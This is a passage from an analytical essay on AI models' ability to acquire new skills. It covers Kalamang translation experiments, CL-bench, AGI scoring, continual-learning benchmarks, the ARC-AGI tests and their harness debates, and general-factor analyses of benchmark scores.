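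Aycock and colleagues tried both methods on Kalamang. They fine-tuned a small translation model on the grammar's example sentences, which took an hour on one processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini 1.5 Flash with the whole book in its input (34.4). It did worse into English, scoring 28.6 against Gemini's 34.4. These scores use chrF++, a stricter measure that also reflects word order, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. The fine-tuned model can translate without the book, whereas Gemini would have to process about 100,000 words again for each request unless the software saves the results from the first time.

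### Examples and explanations

Aycock and colleagues mainly wanted to know which parts of the book helped. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its explanations of the grammar, and gave Gemini each part separately. The table shows the results on a combined test of 100 sentences.

| In the model's input | Approximate words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Kalamang material | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
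| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Its example sentences with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples take up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all the improvement. A word list improved translation into Kalamang more than 81,000 words of explanation did. The explanations helped a little by themselves, but they also mention many Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues found that the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the input predicted the scores well, and that the explanations added nothing significant beyond this. In Guarani, which the model already knew slightly, adding the whole grammar book lowered its score from 26.6 to 22.2.

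Gemini therefore seems to have translated by finding words and phrases next to their English equivalents and recombining them. In one of the book's examples, *sorat* consists of *sor*, "fish", and an ending that marks the fish as the thing eaten. A student who reads the rule can add the ending to any suitable noun. A learner that relies on examples can acquire only the skills for which it has seen enough of them. This limits premise 5, since many trades have a manual but no collection of a thousand solved cases.

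The model could make some use of grammar. Aycock and colleagues also asked it to tell real Kalamang sentences from copies with the words in the wrong order. It did best when given the examples and a standardised list of the language's grammatical features, a combination that improved accuracy by up to 3 percentage points over the examples alone and 8 over the whole book. The form of the explanation evidently matters, and the Kalamang grammar was written for linguists, not learners. Gemini 1.5 Flash was also a cheaper model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do with a rulebook.

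### Invented laws and a drone manual

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on a much wider range of material. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents containing knowledge that models could not have picked up in training, such as the legal system of a fictional country, a new programming language or measurements from an experiment. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that require this knowledge, with an average of about 17 criteria for judging each answer. The documents contain everything a model needs, so it cannot fail by searching badly. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks.

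With them, the ten models solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the errors are still informative. In one task, the model had to give instructions for flying an urgent delivery of hazardous goods by drone, and was told to use an override command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but it left out the compulsory airspace request, which was in the manual, and never entered the drone's number or destination.

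The scoring makes the models look worse than they are, because an answer fails if it misses a single criterion. A model with a 92 per cent chance of meeting each of 17 criteria, independently of the others, would meet all 17 only 24 per cent of the time. About a third of GPT-5.1's failed answers also contained formatting errors, which have little to do with learning. But strict scoring suits some work, since a client is unlikely to accept a tax return with one wrong entry out of 17.

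The models did better when the documents stated the rules than when the models had to discover a pattern in data. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the questions about laws and regulations, while the average for experiments, observations and simulations was under 12 per cent. In the Kalamang result, by contrast, examples helped more than explanations. Together the two results suggest that models learn most easily from material they can apply without much inference. A translator can reuse pieces of the examples directly, whereas a table of measurements is of little use until someone has worked out the law behind it.

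Hidden requirements do not explain the failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements from CL-bench back to the tasks and documents, and found that 72 per cent were stated explicitly and only 0.4 per cent were impossible to derive. It also tried twelve methods for helping models use the documents, but none did much better than putting everything in the input. Models have similar trouble on *CLBench-V*, which tests learning from images as well as text. The best of six models scored 0.28 overall.

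### A score of zero for memory

Even a model that solved every task in CL-bench would have no information about the fictional country in its next conversation unless someone supplied the documents again. This weakness stands out in *A Definition of AGI*, where Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score models on ten cognitive abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a model that scored 100 would be an AGI by their definition.

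| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, and two years later only memory storage was still at zero. The tests for memory storage are easy for people. In one, the model has to recall a name from the day before. In another, it has to lay out a balance sheet according to a standard it discussed with the user earlier in the week. Retrieval is a separate ability, measured by how quickly and accurately the model can produce what it already knows.

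The total score may understate how much this one gap matters. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight, and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with geometric means, which multiply the parts together, so any score near zero sharply lowers the result. For example, GPT-5's results for four kinds of working memory have an ordinary average of 43.8 per cent but a geometric mean of 1.9. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the general point. They write that a model with a total of 90 and no memory storage would suffer from "amnesia", and recommend reporting all ten scores.

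Klotz's argument depends less on the choice of average than on the zero. An AGI that could learn almost any skill would still be much less useful if it lost every new skill at the end of the conversation. For example, the accountant would have to relearn the Portuguese tax rules every morning.

### Learning on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, calls the lack of continual learning, meaning lasting learning after training, a "huge bottleneck". He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools to help produce his podcast. Patel thinks AI has spread slowly in large companies because models lack basic abilities, which makes it hard to get ordinary human work out of them, and not because managers are cautious, as some people claim. A new employee may be of little use in her first week but become valuable because she remembers which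 of her mistakes the boss corrected.

Developers can compensate by training a model on more skills before releasing it. In a December 2025 essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't need a special training phase for every program they might use, and Patel argues that building these environments will be pointless if models can soon learn on the job. If they can't, he argues, AGI is not imminent.

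The second half of this dilemma is stronger than the first. Even people who learn well on the job go to school first, and a firm with a thousand copies of a model might prefer to train it once in a common program than have each copy learn separately. But nobody can prepare a model for the habits of a particular firm's Portuguese branch, or for work that does not exist yet, and that is where Klotz's meta-capability would be most useful.

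One reply is that a model can keep its knowledge outside its parameters. Dou and colleagues recommend putting the necessary knowledge in the input, which makes the model a specialist immediately and avoids "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites old skills. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is also less sceptical than Patel. In his experience, once he has worked out how to get an AI to do something, the problem is solved for good.

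Laboratories have pursued this approach in their products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, describes an experimental feature for the company's coding tool, Codex. The model can search earlier messages and the output of programs it has run for requirements or test results missing from its notes. This improves its access to earlier information without changing its parameters.

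Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "contortions" that hide the missing ability. Long inputs take a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and they think this approach will fail for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. Searching a database retrieves facts but doesn't change how someone works, as experience does. They suggest adding a small module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. But if notes made a model as useful as an experienced employee, where the knowledge was stored would matter little in practice. In the argument for AGI's wide application, the accountant may use a tax program, so she should be allowed to use a notebook too.

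### Does practice help?

Experiments can test whether notes and long inputs are good enough. *Continual Learning Bench*, led by Snorkel AI and researchers at Berkeley and Wisconsin, gives models six series of related tasks, such as fixing problems in the same software or playing 120 hands of poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. Each system goes through a series twice, once with whatever it has kept from earlier tasks and once with its memory wiped after every task. The difference between the two results is its gain from experience.

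All twelve systems did better with memory. On a scale where 0 is the result without memory and 1 is a reference ceiling, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.24 with the earlier tasks in its input and 0.18 with a notepad. GPT-5.4 gained 0.19 and 0.16 in the same two setups. A memory add-on called Mem0 raised GPT-5.4's gain to 0.22, but its overall performance was lower than with the earlier tasks in its input. These systems could clearly learn from experience, but none got a quarter of the way to the ceiling. The newest model in the results is Claude Opus 4.7.

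ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) followed models for longer, as they worked on 134 tasks for twelve hours each. Their average scores closely fitted this curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the level it approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half that level, and β determines how steeply the score rises. For GPT-5.5, the fitted values were S_max = 0.60, t_mid = 0.9 hours and β = 0.53, so its score would rise from about 0.31 after one hour to 0.44 after six and 0.48 after twelve. But a system that learned nothing and kept the best of many attempts would also improve with time, so the curve alone does not measure learning.

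The research organisation Epoch AI tried to measure it with *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game that models are unlikely to have encountered in training. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no improvement over as many as 30 games. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed far fewer of the 21 objectives than an expert, who completed 20. The models took needless damage and kept choosing similar sets of cards, even though the early games did not count towards their scores. Giving them an experienced player's guide, which amounted to an answer key, added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

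That finding was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's results with and without eight practice games, taking the better of two scored games in both cases. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more. GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. This was a legitimate discovery, since the best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it to test a wider range of skills. Leading models now score above the median of the 13 people who completed the experiment, and occasionally match the best of them. Astra also learns quickly in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that it needed fewer actions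 than people did.

The models in Epoch AI's test can keep details only by writing notes, because the software summarises older parts of the record whenever the record grows too long. An outside audit in July found that the models' notes contradicted themselves and were filled with irrelevant anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors wanted Epoch AI to make the models reorganise their notes regularly, but it declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. Giving some models 18 games instead of 10 did not make up for poor notes. The extra games made so little difference that Epoch AI stopped adding them in September, although people can need dozens to master the game.

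## ARC-AGI: measuring how efficiently a system learns

A model that improved at Epoch AI's board game would still have learned only one game. The ARC-AGI tests are the most direct attempt so far to measure the capacity to learn separately from any particular skill, because each puzzle or game has rules that are new to the test-taker. François Chollet created the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two more.

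### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that a machine's skill at a task is a poor measure of its intelligence, because developers can increase that skill by supplying more experience or built-in knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games, and Stockfish's programmers built in chess knowledge over decades. With unlimited experience or built-in knowledge, even a system that generalises very poorly can become very good at one task.

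Skill is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, probably with abilities that would have helped her learn many other things. But a chess program may owe its skill to the intelligence of the people who wrote it. Chollet concludes that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire a broad range of skills.

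He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Without the weights it gives to different tasks and different courses of training, his formula is:

intelligence = average over the tasks in the scope of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

The scope is the range of tasks used to judge the system. A program might score highly if the scope is board games and close to zero if the scope also includes carpentry, so a score is meaningful only for a chosen scope.

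The terms other than skill depend on the lengths of programs, as Legg's measure of complexity does. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 1,000 bits long. Prior knowledge is the share of those bits that the learner has at the start, and experience is the share that the training examples supply. A repeated example adds to experience only if the learner failed to absorb it before. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing from the shortest program that handles all the training examples. If an exam consists only of the practice questions, nothing is missing, so a student who memorises the answers gets no credit for intelligence, however high her mark.

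Suppose two trainees learn to run a new ledger perfectly, which counts as a skill of 1. The generalisation difficulty is 0.4, and each has prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3, so her result is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1. The second needs 0.7 and gets 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 0.5, so by this measure the first trainee is twice as intelligent on this task.

As with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real tasks. ARC-AGI is designed to avoid the problem by making them equal for every test-taker. Everyone gets the same few examples, no rule appears twice, and the rules use only "core knowledge" that nearly everybody has, such as counting and the idea that objects persist. If two test-takers start out equal, the one with the higher score must have learned more efficiently. However, a language model and a person do not start out equal, and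 much of the argument over the scores is about that difference.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the test-taker sees two to six pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids (Case and Danger, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026). She has to work out the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. One public puzzle from the first version shows green lines on a black background. In the "after" grids, every black area fully enclosed by green cells has turned yellow, while areas with a gap in their border have stayed black.

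Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, usually combine two or more rules. People take about five minutes to solve each one, compared with about 30 seconds for a puzzle in the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the first version's private puzzles, and that at least two untrained people solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2.

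Language models did poorly on the first version for about five years. Making them larger helped little, but scores rose quickly once developers trained models to reason at length before answering. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90 per cent on both versions, as Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

The foundation suspects that some of this skill came from developers training their models on similar puzzles, intentionally or not. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles written in digits, without mentioning ARC-AGI or that the digits stood for colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. This strongly suggests that the model was trained on a good deal of ARC-AGI material. A company could also use a model to generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train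 the model on the correct ones. Few of the test's puzzles would then be very different from anything the model had practised.

Case and Danger took the opposite approach and relied on built-in knowledge. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns. It has no neural network. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24 per cent, it scored 31.53 per cent on the competition's leaderboard.

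AlexNot's score is modest, but it shows that a system can solve some of these puzzles without any text or knowledge of the world to draw on. A modest score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence that a system could learn bookkeeping or Greek. AlexNot's method is not limited to grids, however, since a variant rediscovered known equations in physics and biology from noisy measurements.

### Games without instructions

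ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the first level of each is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Twenty-five of the games are public. The foundation keeps the other 110 private and tests commercial models on 55 of them.

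In one public game, cd82, the screen shows a container and a pattern in the top left corner. One key rotates the container and another pours paint. The player has to discover that the container's orientation determines which side gets painted, and that the aim is to reproduce the pattern. Eight of the eleven people who tried the game completed every level.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it noticed the rotation by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for one about sand or flooding. Models often mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and this knowledge hindered them. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves with a mistaken theory of what clicking did, then relied on that theory in the second level and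 got stuck.

The scoring penalises players who succeed by trying everything. For each completed level:

score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25 per cent. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, here 50, so a completed level earns at least 4 per cent and an unfinished one earns nothing. Only moves in the game count as actions, and the model can think for any length of time between them.

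Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, and a model that completes only the first three at human speed scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 per cent. The total score is the average over all games. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. If every game had five levels, it could have reached that score by finishing only the tutorial level in about four of the 55 games at human speed.

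### The human baseline

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* noted. The AI figure is an average of squared efficiencies, while the human figure means that at least two people completed each game.

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to play at a centre in San Francisco, and about ten of them tried each game. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The foundation revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the public games, which are easier than the private ones. In total, players finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.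 Only two of fourteen players finished the game bp35.

OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games under the scoring rule used for models. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but its estimate fits the number of games that people completed. Alberto's claim that humans "reliably score >90%" is inconsistent with that number.

The first human baseline was also demanding. For each game it used the second-best of the ten players, and one player's lucky early choice could set a standard that later players were unlikely to match. The foundation therefore replaced the second-best player with the median player on each level. It also let a level's score go somewhat above 100 per cent, so that very efficient play on one level could make up for poor play on another. These changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

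The median still covers only the people who completed the level. In the game sp80, two of twelve testers completed the last level, so that level's baseline depends on those two. A model with a perfect score has therefore matched the typical successful player on every level of every game, which is much more than the typical player did.

### Results from March to November 2026

The table gives the best-known results on the private games.

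| Model | Date (2026) | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | OpenAI's | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | not stated | 100% |

The last result comes from TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which says that the foundation confirmed it.

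Few people at the foundation seem to have expected such rapid progress. Lukas Donkers, who designed some of the games, told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that only a system "built from a completely new paradigm" would master them, but OpenAI says Astra came from pre-training and reinforcement learning, both established methods. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had also expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average.

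Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It reduced each game to a few logical rules and invented a shorthand for them, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded part of a plan. In a separate trial, where it could also write and run code, it wrote one program to find routes through a maze patrolled by guards, others to handle fights and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Opus 4.7 had noticed what individual keys did but could not build that sort of model from its observations.

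### Is memory part of the learner?

Astra's two September scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. At launch the foundation decided to give all models the same minimal harness because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, and people who know the games can put much of their own intelligence into a harness. Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Push to Talk that he separates the model from the harness at the API, the interface through which customers use a model. Anything a company offers all its customers behind that interface counts as part of the model, unless the company built it specifically for the test.

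The foundation's evidence for this policy came from a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed using three of the public games. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of a fourth game but stayed at zero on a fifth. The foundation concluded that success with such a harness does not carry over to unseen games. But neither of these games was among the three used to develop the harness, so the example shows that success carried over to one and not the other.

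In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made a different complaint, about the standard harness. Before each move, GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately and then writes a reply. The harness kept the replies but discarded the reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages whenever the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that retains the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

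The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3 per cent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. But Opus 5 was tested on the harder private games, where Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the standard harness, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better. In a reply quoted in the article, Chollet rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

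The foundation now publishes both kinds of score. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with its private reasoning switched off, 34 points more than in the standard harness at its highest reasoning setting. Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness without private reasoning (35.2 per cent) than with a little of it (17.5 per cent). Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately puts more of its thinking into its replies, which the standard harness keeps.

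Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent. That is still a large improvement in two months.

Constantin's title goes too far, though, because OpenAI's harness contains no information about the games. Astra's memory holds only what it saw or worked out for itself. In Chollet's formula, keeping this memory adds neither prior knowledge nor new experience, whereas a strategy written by someone who knows the games would add prior knowledge. A person also remembers on her tenth move why she made her ninth, and nobody counts this as outside help. This kind of memory is better regarded as part of the learner, so 99.9 per cent is the better measure of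 how well Astra and its software together learn these games.

Kamradt's test gives the same answer, since OpenAI offers these settings to its customers generally. But a stored record is more reliable than human memory, and the human testers had no paper for notes, so the comparison with people may now favour the machine slightly. The 62.7 per cent score is still useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. It also measures whether a model can tell which of its thoughts it will need later and write them down, a skill that matters at work. The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to master the games in this way. Neither score shows whether Astra is capable of continual learning, which would mean retaining something after a game ends.

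### What a near-perfect score proves

Astra learned 55 unfamiliar games without any change to its parameters, while DeepMind had to train a new AlphaZero network for each of three games. This is good evidence for premise 3 on a small scale, since one system acquired many skills that nobody had taught it individually. It is also better evidence than a high score on a school examination, because a model may have learned the answers to the examination in training.

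How efficiently Astra learned is harder to establish. The number of actions measures experience within a game, but Chollet's formula also counts the knowledge the learner starts with. The foundation acknowledges that a company could train a model on large numbers of artificial games resembling ARC-AGI-3. Such training would raise the model's score but lower its intelligence by Chollet's definition, because the model would start with more knowledge and the games would require less generalisation. Making the private games unlike the public ones reduces the risk. Kamradt says that the foundation also asks companies whether they have trained on ARC-AGI, but its report on Astra does not include an answer from OpenAI.

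Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had also been trained on text about a great many video games, and both scored below half a per cent, so such text cannot by itself explain Astra's result. Astra's gain came from better training, a better design or practice on similar games, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

The scoring also ignores the cost of running the system. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried. Astra can learn these games, but at that price an employer would have hired a person. Such prices can fall quickly, so this is a weak objection to what future systems could do.

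Scope, in Chollet's sense, is a more lasting limit on what the score can prove. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC-AGI-3 samples a small part of that range. Its games wait for the player to move, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, whereas someone settling a dispute with a client may have none of these advantages. An average over 55 such games therefore estimates how well a system learns games of this kind. Extending that estimate to almost any intellectual task requires the same extrapolation as in the accountant's case.

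For this reason, the foundation wrote of Astra that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and it had said at launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. But in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says he personally believes that the company has reached AGI, though he leaves users to judge whether Astra meets the definition. He and the foundation may partly mean different things by AGI, since OpenAI's charter defines it by the work a system can do and the foundation defines it by what a system can learn. Astra's successor also gives some reason for caution, since TecStudio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on an index of coding ability and that users complained that it repeated steps in long tasks.

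Donkers thought the test would be more conclusive if machines failed it. As long as no machine could master the games, he said, people could be "very confident" that AGI did not exist. This follows from the foundation's definition, because some people can learn every one of the games. But it assumes that a low score reflects the model's ability, and Sol scored low partly because its harness discarded its reasoning. The average person also scores well below 100 per cent, so a system could have a broad capacity to learn and still fail many of the games.

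The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, though the foundation had released no official material on it when they wrote. The scoring would have to change, because ARC-AGI-3 compares a model with people who have already completed the same level, and a new invention has no earlier human results to compare with.

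## Whether AI test scores share one general factor

GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games makes success at bookkeeping more likely only if the two have something in common. Astra may use one capacity for both, or its developers may have trained it in thousands of separate skills that together cover most of what people test. Several researchers have looked for an answer in the correlations between AI models' scores on different tests, as Spearman did with schoolchildren's scores.

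### Hundreds of models and a dozen tests

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and removed near-duplicates to leave 591. They compared these models' scores on twelve tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and knowledge. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, whereas mental tests in people typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people.

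Nine of the twelve tests came from a single collection of exam questions, MMLU, and the three knowledge scores among these correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. None of the twelve tested vision, short-term memory or speed. Psychologists would probably find a larger *g* in people too if they used only school examinations. Ilić and Gignac concede that this narrow selection may have inflated their factor, but point out that even the verbal parts of a standard IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

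Two papers from 2026 report similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* put the figure at almost 70 per cent, but also found two further factors larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI had already found a second dimension in 2025, which it called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it. These models were good at long tasks with tools and weaker at vision and mathematics.

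These percentages are not strictly comparable because researchers calculate them in two ways. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the difference. A factor model, like Ilić and Gignac's, includes an error term for each test. Principal component analysis, which Ruan and colleagues used in 2024 to predict the performance of larger models, does not, so its estimates of ability include noise from individual tests.

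### Is the factor just progress?

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which would produce a general factor by itself. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 tests, but only 19 models had results on all five of his core tests. Among those 19, the first principal component, the single score that captures as much of the variance in results as possible, accounted for 90 per cent of it. He then fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and measured how far each model was above or below it. The first component of these differences still accounted for 77 per cent of their variance, so progress over time explains only a small part of the factor.

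Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four of the tests, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released after developers began training models to reason at length. He admits that four models are too few to confirm this. Even random scores for four models on four tests would typically produce a first component that accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance.

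Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation has a similar weakness. After he removed the general component, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, and the average was −0.24. But removing a component on which all five tests count about equally, as he did, has nearly the same effect as subtracting each AI system's average score from its five scores. The remainders must then add up to zero, so low ones must offset any high one. Even if the scores were random, the remainders would have an average correlation of −0.25.

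### Basic, standard and premium

A strong general factor could exist even if models had no general capacity. Suppose a company sells office software in three editions, each with a tax program, a translator and a spelling checker. All three programs are poor in the basic edition, better in the standard edition and best in the premium edition. Across the editions, scores for tax, translation and spelling would be almost perfectly correlated, and one factor would account for nearly all the variance. But that factor would measure how much the company spent on each edition, since the programs share no code and improving one would not improve the others.

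Language models may be similar. Developers usually train larger models on more text about every subject, including law, chemistry and computer code. A larger model would then do better in every subject even if it had learned each one separately. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's score on the general factor and its number of parameters, so size accounts for about 29 per cent of the differences in that score. The amount and quality of training data could account for much of the rest, but Ilić and Gignac did not have this information for enough models to check. Krakauer's adjustment for release dates doesn't remove the problem, because models released in the same month can have very different training budgets.

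Ilić and Gignac therefore leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only "achievement", which a model could accumulate subject by subject. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adds that high correlations may show that many of the tests measure the same thing.

A weak factor would not refute premise 1 either. If all models had a general capacity equally, it would hardly show in the differences between their scores, just as speech hardly showed in those between Spearman's pupils.

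### Train on mathematics, test on everything else

An experiment could separate the two explanations. A researcher would train one copy of a model further on mathematics and a second copy, by the same amount, on material it already knew. The researcher would then test both copies on law, translation and other subjects that the mathematics did not cover. The first copy should score higher than the second if mathematics strengthens something that the other subjects also use, but no higher if each skill is separate, as in the office software.

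Premise 1 is about acquiring skills, so testing it requires one more step. The researcher could teach both copies something new, such as Kalamang, and count how many examples each needed to reach the same standard. Needing fewer examples would be more direct evidence of a capacity to learn than better scores in law, which might only mean that the model had learned to check its answers or follow the required format.

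Maggie Huan and colleagues did something like the first part in 2025, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of one open model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement, with rewards for correct answers, generally improved in other subjects too, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at other things. Other developers had already trained models to reason, and most of those that did well in mathematics had improved little elsewhere.

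The effect of learning mathematics on other subjects therefore depends on how the model learns it, which neither simple explanation predicts. The reinforcement learning result is more encouraging for premise 1 than the studies of people, in whom chess or memory training had almost no effect on unrelated abilities. But reinforcement learning may mainly strengthen a habit of working through problems in steps, which the model had already picked up from its original training text. That habit is useful in many subjects and could count as part of a meta-capability, but it would help little with tasks that are hard for other reasons, such as recognising a face or remembering a client's preferences.

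### Equal averages, different spreads

A general factor describes a group of models and does not measure how general any one of them is. Adding many copies of one unusual model to the group could change the factor considerably, even if the other models stayed the same. In 2021, researchers proposed a measure of generality for a single system.

The measure requires a scale of difficulty. For each level of difficulty, the researchers plot the share of tasks that the system solves, and the area under the resulting curve is its capability. A system is perfectly general if it solves every task up to some level and none above it. The spread measures how far a system departs from this pattern:

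spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of solved tasks − capability))

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. The researchers also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1.

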